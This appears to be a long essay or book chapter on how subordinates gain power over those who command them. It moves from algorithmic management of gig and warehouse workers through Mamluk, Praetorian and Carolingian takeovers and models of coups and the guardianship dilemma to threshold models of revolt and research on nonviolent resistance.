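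### What managers do with algorithms

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to do work that supervisors used to do, such as allocating tasks, checking performance and deciding who keeps a job. *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a research review by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, found that employers direct workers by restricting what they can see and do and by recommending actions. Employers evaluate workers by recording their behaviour and collecting ratings, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others.

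With suitable software, an employer can record, compare and react to the work of a thousand people almost continuously, whereas a human supervisor would miss most of it. Workers may not know what the employer counts, and there may be nobody present who can bend a rule in exchange for a favour. Kellogg and colleagues nevertheless found plenty of resistance, which they called "algoactivism". Workers ignored instructions, manipulated the data, made private arrangements with customers, organised online and went to court.

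Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft use software to decide which driver to offer a trip and what to pay for it. The driver usually decides when to work and whether to accept. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told the television station WJLA that they switched off their apps together for a minute or two, so that the software would register a shortage and raise the price, and then switched them on again. They formed a coalition in Emerson's sense and won a better fare for the next trip, but the companies still chose the pricing formula.

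A company can also change the formula that sets drivers' pay. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with British drivers and union organisers to study 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers, before and after Uber introduced a more variable system of "dynamic pricing". Pay fell, Uber's share of the fare rose, and drivers spent longer waiting for work. Pay also became less predictable, which makes a pricing rule harder to exploit. The drivers were not a random sample, and a comparison over time can't exclude other causes, such as more drivers competing for trips. There is no evidence that Uber made the change in response to drivers' tactics, but the change shows how much the company could alter the terms of drivers' work by itself.

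Collecting records gives drivers some of the information they lack. In *FairFare*, Dana Calacci and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they developed with a Colorado ride-hailing union to estimate how much of each fare the company kept. They gathered data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Organisers said in interviews that the results had influenced the wording and passage of a 2024 state law requiring companies to disclose more. The organisers had an interest in the tool's success, but if they were right, the drivers won a lasting concession through the legislature, which the companies had to obey.

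Small victories over the app may also make drivers more willing to keep working, which suits the company. In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), based on seven years of following the industry, Lindsey Cameron found that some drivers generally went along with the app's prompts, while others manipulated the information they gave it. Both groups came to see themselves as skilful people making choices, and both put energy into the work.

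Couriers for the American company DoorDash can see an offer and refuse it. In a campaign called #DeclineNow, some urged one another to refuse any order paying less than seven dollars, hoping to force the company to offer more. But the company needs only one courier to accept. Suppose each nearby courier refuses a low offer nine times in ten, independently of the others. Five couriers will all refuse it about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), but twenty will all refuse it only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). DoorDash also gave privileges to couriers who accepted a high proportion of offers, so refusing too many could mean losing those privileges. Individual couriers could get better-paid orders by refusing low offers, but where couriers were plentiful, this hardly changed the balance of power between them and the company.

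Ya-Wen Lei's *Delivering Solidarity* (2021) compares two kinds of food delivery work in China, drawing on 68 interviews, fieldwork and 87 strikes and protests. "Gig" couriers signed up through an app and took orders as they came, while "service" couriers worked for local contractors with set schedules and managers. Software controlled and annoyed both groups. Lei found that the contractors' legal and organisational arrangements contained the service couriers' grievances, whereas gig work made grievances worse and collective protest more appealing. One reason may be that service couriers had a manager to complain to. If so, strikes may become more likely when a company removes the people with whom workers can make small bargains.

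An Amazon warehouse worker has less discretion than a driver. Software assigns her each item, and her scanner records how quickly she handles it and how long she stops. For *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), Teke Wiggin interviewed workers about the company's campaign against a union in Bessemer, Alabama. He found that Amazon sent anti-union messages through the devices and apps it normally used for work instructions. It also enforced some of the software's requirements less strictly, which he called "algorithmic slack-cutting".

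This resembles the Trenton guard who overlooked small offences to keep his cellblock quiet, but the workers had less control over the concession. Amazon relaxed discipline because it expected them to organise, and it could tighten discipline again once the threat of a union had passed. In the first vote, in 2021, workers rejected the union by 1,798 to 738. Nobody knows how many voted against it because discipline had been relaxed. Officials ordered a new vote because of the company's conduct, and the second result was much closer and remained in dispute.

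Workers have also sought rules that bring people back into decisions about their accounts. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 requires that a person, not software alone, decide whether to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law. A driver who loses his account would then have someone he could hold to the company's own rules, as Mathiesen's prisoners held prison staff to theirs. How much he gains will depend on whether that person has the authority and time to change the decision.

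## When guards, ministers and slave soldiers take over

The maintenance men in Crozier's tobacco factories could stop a workshop, but they never told the director how to run the monopoly. Some subordinates have gone further and taken command of the people who used to command them. This usually begins when a ruler hands over control of his soldiers, his information or his government because he can't manage everything himself. The people he relies on gain skills and followers that he lacks, until he can neither do without them nor replace them. Often they discover how strong they are only when he dies or tries to dismiss them.

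### The Mamluks in Egypt

Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt from 1240 to 1249, belonged to the Ayyubid dynasty that Saladin had founded. He distrusted his relatives and much of his army, so he bought Turkic boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea and had them trained as cavalry. These soldiers were called *mamluks*, "owned men". A mamluk was normally freed after training, but he owed his career to the man who had bought him. The boys arrived without family or property, a condition Patterson called natal alienation, and al-Salih counted on this to make them depend on him.

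Al-Salih's mamluks depended on him, but they had also grown up together, and their loyalty to him and to one another did not extend to his family. Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusading army under Louis IX was advancing on Cairo. His mamluks did much to defeat it, and the Egyptians captured Louis the following April. The new sultan was al-Salih's son Turanshah, whom his father had kept far away on the upper Tigris. Turanshah began giving posts to the men he had brought with him. His father's mamluks feared for their positions, and on 2 May 1250 a group of them killed him. Turanshah had no other force in Egypt that could have protected him from the mamluks, and his first attempts to replace some of them had alerted the others that they might be next.

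The reversal came over the few months after the killing. Al-Salih's widow Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, ruled until July, when her new husband Aybak, a mamluk officer, took the throne. Five days later the officers made a small Ayyubid boy sultan, to satisfy people who still wanted a ruler from that dynasty, and let Aybak govern for him. The boy, whose family had bought the slave soldiers, remained sultan in name until 1254.

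Egypt's peasants paid for the army both before and after the mamluks took power in 1250. The new rulers kept buying boys to serve as soldiers, so former slaves now owned slaves. Mamluks ruled Egypt for 267 years, until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, but individual sultans were much less secure. Many tried to leave the throne to their sons, and another powerful mamluk repeatedly took it instead. The mamluks kept power as a group partly because each generation of purchased soldiers could overthrow a sultan's heir, as the first generation had overthrown Turanshah.

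### The Praetorian Guard

Roman emperors entrusted their safety to the Praetorian Guard. Augustus, the first emperor, established it as a permanent force in 27 BC, and under his successor Tiberius its commander gathered it into a single camp at Rome. The legions were mostly on distant frontiers, so the Guard was by far the largest body of trained soldiers near the palace.

In AD 41, officers of the Guard killed the emperor Caligula. While senators discussed whether to have another emperor, the guardsmen proclaimed his uncle Claudius, who paid each of them 15,000 sesterces. They had good reason to want an emperor, since a restored republic would not have needed them. In 193, guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax less than three months into his reign and invited bids for the throne. Didius Julianus won by promising each man 25,000 sesterces.

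An emperor could punish a guardsman, as Claudius did when he had the officer who struck Caligula executed. He could even replace the whole Guard. In 193 Septimius Severus marched on Rome with an army from the Danube, tricked the guardsmen into parading unarmed, dismissed them, and filled the Guard with men from his own legions. But he still needed armed men around him, and the new guards had the same opportunities as the old ones. The Guard survived until 312, when Constantine abolished it after it had fought for his rival.

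The Guard reversed its relation with the emperor only occasionally, and only over who held the throne. For decades at a time it obeyed him. Its commanders rarely sought the throne themselves, though one, Macrinus, took it in 217 and held it for fourteen months. The bribes came from the imperial treasury, and so largely from provincial taxpayers, who had no say in the bidding.

### The mayors of the palace

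The Frankish mayors took over much more slowly. The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now mostly France and western Germany, from the fifth century. Their mayor of the palace began as head of the royal household, managing the king's estates and able to influence who saw the king. By the seventh century he also led armies and had a large say in who received land and office. Several kings came to the throne as children, so mayors governed for them, and nobles came to expect rewards from the mayor. A king who wanted his power back as an adult needed followers but had little left to offer them.

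From 687 one family, later called the Carolingians, dominated the office of mayor of the palace. One of them, Charles Martel, governed for the last four years of his life without a king. His sons put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne in 743. In 751 the remaining mayor, Pippin, sent Childeric to a monastery and became king himself, with the pope's approval.

The family had therefore held most of the power for over sixty years before it took the title. It had reason to wait, because an ancestor called Grimoald had been killed in the previous century for putting his own son on the throne. Belief in the royal bloodline helped the kings keep their title long after they had lost most of their power. The familiar picture of the last Merovingians as idle men in ox carts comes largely from writers who served the Carolingians and needed to justify their usurpation, so the kings may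 have been less feeble than it suggests. After 751, the peasants on the royal estates had a new landlord but owed much the same dues.

### Officials who know more than their masters

The mayors had armies, but a minister can gain power over a ruler without one. Weber argues in *Bureaucracy* that a political master dealing with trained officials is always a "dilettante facing the expert". He thinks this holds whether the master is a king, an elected president, a parliament or the whole people. Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Diplomacy and war require some secrecy, but Weber thinks officials keep far more secret than that and naturally prefer a parliament too ill-informed to challenge them.

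An absolute monarch is in one way the weakest of these masters, because he gets his information only from the officials he is trying to control. Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who issued angry decrees for the abolition of serfdom. His officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur, which left the serfs no better off. The king's lack of information may not fully explain his failure, since many local officials were landowning nobles who benefited from serfdom.

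Weber describes several ways for rulers to defend themselves. A ruler can put his experts on a council and make each argue his case in front of the others, so that they check one another. He can keep many ambitious candidates waiting for promotion, and recruit officials who have no private income and can't afford to lose their posts. He can also find sources of information outside the hierarchy. In Persia, telegraph officials had orders to report events in the provinces directly to the Shah. A constitutional king hears public criticism of his officials, which helps him to control them.

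These defences have drawbacks. Councils are slow, and Weber says rulers abandon them once they need quick and unified decisions. Older councils of elders, which outlived the rulers they advised, often took over the actual power themselves. Under constitutional government, everything reaches the king through a prime minister. This puts him largely under that minister's supervision, in a position similar to that of the Merovingian kings.

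Weber denies that being indispensable is enough to give people power, since slaves would then have been powerful wherever an economy ran on their labour. He also describes the individual official as usually "a small cog" who can neither start nor stop the machine. Officials' power is therefore limited. Frederick's officials could prevent him from freeing the serfs, but they couldn't depose him and send him to a monastery. To depose a ruler, subordinates need to act together and hold something they can use against him, such as an army.

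### The guardianship dilemma

A guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A toy model shows the difficulty. Let *s*, a number between 0 and 1, be the strength of the guard. Suppose that it is both the chance that the guard defeats outsiders and the chance that it betrays the ruler. If the two are independent, the ruler survives with probability

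s(1 − s)

A guard with a strength of 0.1 gives the ruler a 9 per cent chance of surviving, because outsiders will probably defeat it, and a guard with a strength of 0.9 gives him the same chance, because it will probably betray him. His best choice is a guard with a strength of 0.5, which still gives him only a 25 per cent chance.

Now suppose that he pays the guards well and has rival forces watch them, so that the chance of betrayal falls to a fifth of their strength. His chance of survival becomes

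s(1 − 0.2s)

This rises to 0.8 at full strength, so he no longer has a reason to keep the guard weak. In general, if the chance of betrayal is *k* times the guard's strength, he should keep the guard below full strength only when *k* is above one half. If betrayal were impossible, as some people imagine it would be with automated enforcement, his chance would be *s*. But a ruler who faces the danger every year, with a 0.8 chance of surviving each time, has only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.8¹⁰).

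McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that whoever seizes power must then face the enemy that made the ruler raise an army. The toy model leaves out this threat, as if betrayal ended the guard's problems. In their model, a ruler appoints a general and gives him resources. The general decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards fights the enemy. An army's strength is its resources multiplied by its commander's ability, and its chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength.

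With the values they use for their graphs, a general gets 0.25 if he stays loyal and the enemy loses, 1 if he takes over and then defeats the enemy, and nothing if he loses either fight. Attempting a coup costs him 0.3, and the ruler's palace defences have a strength of 1. Suppose that his army has a strength of 4, so that a coup succeeds with probability 4/5:

| Enemy's strength | Chance of beating the enemy | General's expected payoff if loyal | General's expected payoff from a coup |
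|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The general rebels when the enemy is weak but not when it is strong, because a throne is worth little if invaders will probably take it.

A ruler who knows the enemy is strong can safely give her commander the full army. If she knows the enemy is weak, she can cut the army's strength to about 2.2, which makes loyalty just worthwhile for him but lowers the chance of victory from 80 to 69 per cent. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that no coups would happen if rulers knew the strength of the enemy they faced.

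They trace the danger to the general's better knowledge of the enemy, the same kind of advantage that Weber's expert has over the dilettante. If the ruler gives him the small army and the enemy turns out to be strong, she has only a 35 per cent chance of survival. If she gives him the large army and the enemy turns out to be weak, he attempts a coup. She then has to survive the coup and beat the enemy without him. Her chance of doing both is only 4 per cent, because on these figures he is sixteen times as able as she is. If those were her only options and troops cost nothing, she should choose the large army only when she is more than about 82 per cent sure that the enemy is strong.

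This predicts more coups in peacetime, when a ruler and her generals can more easily disagree about the danger. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and international crises. They admit there are other explanations, such as the difficulty of organising a plot while the army is fighting.

The model also ends once someone has fought the enemy, but a real ruler still has the army afterwards. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that a ruler could be in grave danger if the threat suddenly disappeared, and might even prefer to keep a rivalry going. Turanshah's death fits this well. His father's mamluks killed him less than a month after Louis's capture, when they had less need of a sultan to unite the country and were starting to lower their expectations of him.

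A guard can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler from a popular uprising. An army that stands aside may never take power, so the toy model would have to count its inaction as a failure to defeat outsiders.

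### Loyal ministers and able ones

Rulers can also try to make betrayal less likely through whom they appoint. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, is the best-known model of this. As McMahon and Slantchev describe it, a clever vizier can better tell whether the ruler's enemy is weak or strong, so he can better judge when betrayal would benefit him. The ruler therefore hires someone duller, who is more likely to stay loyal and costs less to keep loyal. But he avoids a complete fool, who would waste resources preparing for the wrong threats. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea and is often impractical for precise estimates.

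A later model by Egorov and Sonin adds repression, which makes a ruler less likely to fall but gives him more to lose if he does. He therefore cares even more about loyalty and even less about competence. They offer this as an explanation for disasters like Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop a terrible decision. On this account, choosing loyal subordinates over competent ones does keep them from taking over, but it leaves the ruler worse informed and his subjects exposed to his mistakes.

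McMahon and Slantchev think rulers don't have to choose between an able general and a loyal one. Tanks cost money but talent is free, so a ruler who fears a coup should hire the ablest general available and give him fewer tanks. She should choose him from a group that does well under her rule, because he will have less to gain from overthrowing her.

McMahon and Slantchev's evidence is Saddam Hussein's treatment of his generals after the Iran–Iraq War. If he had tolerated competent officers only because of the war, he should have removed them when it ended in 1988. They traced the careers of the 27 men, besides Saddam, who had served in the high command in 1987 or 1988. By 1990 or 1991, eleven had kept their positions and eight had been promoted. Two had retired, two had died, one in combat, and there was no information about the other four. Even if Saddam had purged all four, he would have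 kept 19 of the 25 survivors.

This counts against the idea that dictators always get rid of able commanders in peacetime, but the sample is small and covers one country over two or three years. The generals had also survived years of selection for political reliability, so Saddam may have had little to fear from them. The theoretical argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that a ruler can fully offset a general's talent by cutting his budget. A gifted plotter with few troops of his own may persuade other people's troops to join him. Egorov and Sonin's vizier is dangerous because he is a good judge of his chances, and a smaller budget wouldn't make him a worse one.

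Most models of delegation also assume that the boss stays in charge. The political scientist Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on one in which a dictator's chief deputy can try to take his place.

### How authoritarian leaders lose office

Rulers have good reason to worry about their own side. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by some route other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession. He could establish what happened in 303 cases:

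| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, although the insiders were not always soldiers. He includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, which Khrushchev's colleagues arranged through party meetings. Some insiders were subordinates, like Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who was Tunisia's prime minister when he removed its president in 1987. Others were closer to being the leader's equals. So at most 68 per cent of these 303 leaders fell to their own subordinates, and the 303 include only leaders who fell outside the rules. McMahon and Slantchev report that coups made up nearly 9 per cent of all changes of leader between 1919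 and 2004, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

A ruler's own circle may also stop being a threat. In Svolik's account, the only effective check on a dictator is his allies' threat to replace him. Since a rebellion may fail and the penalty is often death, they may let one power grab pass, and then another. After several of these, he may be too strong for them to remove. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi all reached this position. Stalin lost power to a stroke, Hussein to an invasion and Gaddafi to an uprising. Svolik thinks this is rare, but it means the danger from insiders can shrink the longer a ruler survives it.

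When Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev, the Communist Party still governed and Soviet citizens still could not vote it out. Khrushchev's position was reversed, since he now depended for his pension on a man he had promoted, but almost everyone else only had a new ruler. Removing a whole regime also often replaces one autocracy with another. This happened in about half of the regime changes among 280 autocracies that existed between 1946 and 2010.

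Weber explains why a takeover can change so little. A modern bureaucracy works for anyone who controls the top, and even an occupying enemy need only replace the chief officials. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor in 1890, he was surprised that the ministers he had trained to depend on him carried on without him. Weber thought such bureaucracies made real revolutions harder and harder, and that coups were replacing them. Subordinates who seize a bureaucracy get an organisation that already collects taxes and enforces orders, so they seldom have much reason to dismantle it, though they sometimes do. In Portugal in 1974, junior officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted over forty years, and the country held free elections a year later.

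## When subjects stop obeying

Unlike the officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974, most subjects have no troops, but they usually far outnumber their rulers, who live off their taxes and labour. Writers since the sixteenth century have concluded that subjects could end a tyranny just by refusing to obey. This is true only if the ruler needs something from the people who refuse, or from others who might join them, and even then people seldom refuse together.

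### Rule by opinion

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, La Boétie, a French judge writing in about 1552, argued that a tyrant has only the strength his subjects lend him. They can bring him down without fighting, by withdrawing their support. La Boétie thought they kept supporting him partly out of habit. The first generation submits to force, and its descendants, who have known nothing else, obey "without regret".

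La Boétie argued that domination rests mainly on self-interest. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more profit under the six hundred. This makes his remedy, refusing to obey, harder to apply, because a peasant who refuses has to deal with both the tyrant and thousands of neighbours who profit from the tyranny.

Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wondered how so few people govern so many so easily. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he answered that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant beliefs such as that the government is useful or that the ruler has a right to rule. But he allowed that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, whatever they thought, so long as he led his Mamluks or Praetorian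 guards "like men, by their opinion". Such a ruler needed the good opinion of only a few thousand armed men among millions of subjects.

In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) used "power" differently from Weber and Dahl. For her, power belongs to a group of people acting together and disappears when they stop. Violence depends on implements such as guns, so one person can use it against many. A gunman can take a stranger's wallet, but he can't run a country unless other people act with him. Arendt wrote that "where commands are no longer obeyed, the means of violence are of no use" (quoted in Jurgens, 2015, *When Power Runs Riot*).

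Taken literally, this is too strong, since a government can shoot people who disobey, as Arendt knew. She thought violence could destroy power but never create it, and that Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre if he had used them against Stalin or Hitler. She also observed that slaves had always outnumbered their masters, and attributed the masters' rule to their organised solidarity with one another. On this account, the cooperation that sustains domination may be cooperation among the dominators.

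Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the argument into advice for people living under dictators. He started from the fact that a ruler's own body and mind are no stronger than anyone else's, so his power must come from outside him. Sharp, in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists its sources:

- **authority**, or people's belief that they ought to obey;
- **human resources**, the number of people who help the ruler and how they organise;
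- **skills and knowledge** that those people have;
- **intangible factors**, such as habits of submission or a common faith;
- **material resources**, such as property and money;
- **sanctions**, the punishments he can inflict.

Sharp held that each source of a ruler's power depends on people's cooperation. Even sanctions require someone to make arrests and guard cells. He listed 198 methods of withdrawing cooperation or otherwise resisting without violence, including boycotts, strikes and symbolic protests.

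Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, calls this a consent theory of power and notes that Sharp counts passive acquiescence as consent. Martin is sympathetic but thinks dividing society into a ruler and his subjects leaves out much of its structure. In a large bureaucracy, for example, most people both give and take orders, so it is hard to say from whom they should withdraw their consent.

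### Whose cooperation the ruler needs

Sharp may be right that every ruler needs cooperation, but that doesn't mean a ruler needs everyone's. Refusal threatens him only if he needs the cooperation of the people who refuse, or of others they can win over. A ruler whose income doesn't come from his subjects, for instance, has less to fear from a general strike.

In October 1943, the German occupiers of Denmark tried to round up the country's Jews. They didn't need the Jews' cooperation, but other Danes refused to help, warned the Jews to hide, and took most of them to Sweden in fishing boats. Bernstein's *Violence* recounts that Arendt was tempted to make the story required reading for all students of political science. The rescue was possible partly because there were few German police in the country and the Germans wanted Danish farms and factories to keep working. Sweden was also only a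 few miles away, and a German official had leaked the date of the round-up. The case shows that refusal can work against a very violent opponent, but other occupied countries had fewer of these advantages.

East Timor is a harder case, because Indonesia wanted the territory and could do without its people's consent. It invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its army had largely destroyed the armed resistance. Nearly a third of the population died. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* describes how the survivors turned to people whom the Indonesian government needed. Timorese students in Indonesia worked with its opposition and human rights activists. In 1994, 29 Timorese and Indonesian demonstrators climbed into the grounds of the American embassy in Jakarta and stayed for twelve days, which embarrassed the Indonesian government in front of its foreign backers.

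A British film-maker had also recorded Indonesian troops killing more than 200 people at a funeral procession in 1991, and the film caused outrage abroad. But independence became possible only after Indonesians forced out their own dictator, Suharto, during an economic crisis in 1998. His successor allowed a referendum, in which almost 80 per cent voted for independence. The Timorese had done much to prepare for that chance, but they could not have created it alone.

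Stephan and Chenoweth mention the peace researcher Johan Galtung's related idea that differences of language, religion and culture may reduce a movement's leverage over its opponents. A soldier is probably more reluctant to shoot into a crowd that might include his relatives.

### Granovetter's crowd

Even when a ruler needs all his subjects, someone who refuses alone will probably go to prison and change nothing. Refusing is safer in a large crowd, so each person has reason to wait for the others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) worked out what happens when people differ in how many others they wait for. He defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. This is the point at which he starts to gain more than he loses by joining, so a timid rebel and a brave conservative may have the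 same threshold.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, where a riot may start. One has a threshold of 0, another a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds differ only by one point in one person's threshold, but Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker.

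We can write the process as an equation. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with thresholds of x or less, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If 60 per cent of the crowd have joined the riot, the share at the next step is the share of people whose threshold is 60 per cent or less. If F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or less, the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, two people have thresholds of 1 or less, so a second person joins the first rioter. In the second crowd only the first rioter has a threshold that low, so nobody else joins.

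This sensitivity also appears when thresholds follow a bell curve, which Granovetter tested with an average threshold of 25. When the thresholds are fairly close together, at most about six people riot. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, although the average hasn't changed. A survey of only the average level of discontent would not detect the difference.

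Chance also matters, so two equally angry cities may have very different histories. Suppose that a city has an equal share of people at each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and that 100 of them gather at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. There is another 14 per cent chance that exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. Just over half of such crowds therefore produce one rioter or none.

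Friends also influence people more than strangers do. If someone with a threshold of 50 per cent sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100, he stays out. But suppose he has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. He then counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins in.

The model may explain why rulers break up clubs, unions and churches that pose no obvious threat. If the lone window-breaker in the second crowd had persuaded one friend beforehand to act with him, both people with a threshold of 2 would have joined them, followed by everyone else. A ruler who prevents people from making such agreements does not have to reduce their discontent.

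Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to each person's behaviour in Granovetter's example makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is present. Someone who occasionally acts before reaching their threshold can fill a gap that would otherwise stop the crowd from growing. Real people presumably do this sometimes, so one missing person may delay a revolt without preventing it.

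### Why revolts come as a surprise

People in Granovetter's model can see who has joined, but not how close the others are to joining. The economist Timur Kuran argued that under a feared government they will often guess wrong, because people who dislike the government hide their views while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he concluded that a government that seems unshakeable may collapse after an otherwise insignificant event makes the opposition look slightly larger.

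If the thresholds of all 99 bystanders in Granovetter's second crowd fell to 2, almost everyone would be ready to rebel, but still only one person would act. A police chief who counted protesters would see no change. If one more person then lost patience and acted, the other 98 would join at once.

In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran said that Lenin told an audience a few weeks before the February 1917 revolution that he would never live to see the great revolution. The Iranian Revolution of 1979 and the Arab uprisings of 2011 were also great surprises. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) describes models like Granovetter's as a major influence on the debate about the Arab uprisings.

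Kuran's theory also explains why a revolution looks inevitable afterwards. Once the government has gone, people can safely say they always hated it, and those who actually liked it have reason to say the same. This makes the theory hard to test. A surprising revolt could follow years of concealed hatred, or people could have changed their minds in a few weeks. An interviewer who arrives later will hear much the same story either way. We also can't use the theory to identify which quiet countries are close to revolt, and silence can also mean that most people are content or have given up.

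### Comparing nonviolent and violent campaigns

Sharp supported his case with historical examples, and a sceptic could answer with examples of massacres. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth tried to settle the matter by compiling NAVCO, a dataset of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. They gathered the nonviolent campaigns from the literature and asked experts which ones were missing. They took the violent ones mainly from a list of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

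They classed a campaign as violent if it used significant violence. They counted it as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. They called it a limited success if it won something substantial but less than it wanted, such as local autonomy instead of independence. They counted campaigns still going on in 2006 as failures.

By these rules, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that more people will join a campaign that doesn't ask them to kill, and that soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides if the campaigners aren't trying to kill them.

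The evidence is mixed on whether nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to disobey. Large-scale defections from the security forces, meaning a breakdown in carrying out orders and not just a few desertions, occurred in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. But in a statistical test on all campaigns with enough data, nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether defections occurred. Defections were, however, strongly linked with success. Among the nonviolent campaigns, the ratio of successes to failures was about 46 times higher where there were defections, after adjusting for other factors, though the exact number means little because the comparison covers only 94 campaigns.

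It's less clear how often defections cause a victory and how often soldiers defect because they expect one. When Serbian police refused to fire on demonstrators in 2000, they helped bring down Slobodan Milošević. But a policeman has a threshold too. If he disobeys alone he may be court-martialled, and if he obeys a ruler who falls the next day he may go to prison. He therefore has good reason to defect once he thinks the ruler is finished. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data don't record the order of events, so we can't use their figures to separate the two cases.

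Stephan and Chenoweth found that regime violence had no significant effect on whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded, though they had also expected repression of peaceful protesters to backfire by outraging the public. Repression does seem to have backfired in Bangladesh in 2024, although it had helped keep the government in power for years. Ramaswamy (2026), in *Power, Protest, and Rupture*, argues that the government's violence against student protesters shocked people, brought many more into the streets and exposed divisions within the elite, whose defection led to the regime's collapse.

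### The missing failures

Stephan and Chenoweth say the main limitation of their study is that it can't include nonviolent campaigns that a government crushed before anyone noticed them. By a rough calculation, adding 50 unseen failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns on the list would lower their success rate from 53 to 35 per cent. It would take 104 unseen failures to lower it to the 26 per cent of the violent campaigns, assuming researchers missed no failed violent ones. They surely missed some, since an uprising that the army quickly crushes doesn't cause the 1,000 battle deaths needed to be counted as a violent campaign.

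Alexei Anisin has made two further criticisms, which Wikipedia's *3.5% rule* summarises. He says the dataset leaves out successful violent revolutions and failed nonviolent ones, and that it overlooks the pivotal role of unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, in some revolutions. If so, some victories credited to nonviolence were won by unarmed crowds that used violence. Chenoweth and Christopher Shay have since widened the dataset and corrected errors.

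People may also choose peaceful methods where they already have a better chance of success. Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do better after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. That removes the most obvious alternative explanations, but researchers can't easily measure other factors, such as how much a ruler's officers already disliked him.

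Success in these data is also weak evidence of who will rule next. After months of protest in Sudan, the dictator Omar al-Bashir's own generals removed him in April 2019. They seized full power in 2021, so for most Sudanese the generals had replaced him. A table such as Svolik's could list a case like this under either "popular uprising" or "removal by insiders".

### Lower success rates since 2010

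Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extends the count to 628 campaigns up to the end of 2019, of which 565 had finished. The overall success rates barely changed, at 51 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent for violent ones. But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from about 65 per cent in the 1990s to below 34 per cent since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse over the same period, at 8 per cent, so nonviolence's relative advantage grew.

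One explanation is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements, provoke them into violence and divide their leaders. According to Peace Science Digest, governments have used some form of lethal violence against 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006.

Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Recent movements also rely too much on demonstrations. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports Chenoweth's finding that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than mass demonstrations do. Emerson's account of dependence suggests this is because a strike not only shows a ruler how many people oppose him, as a march does, but also takes away something he needs.

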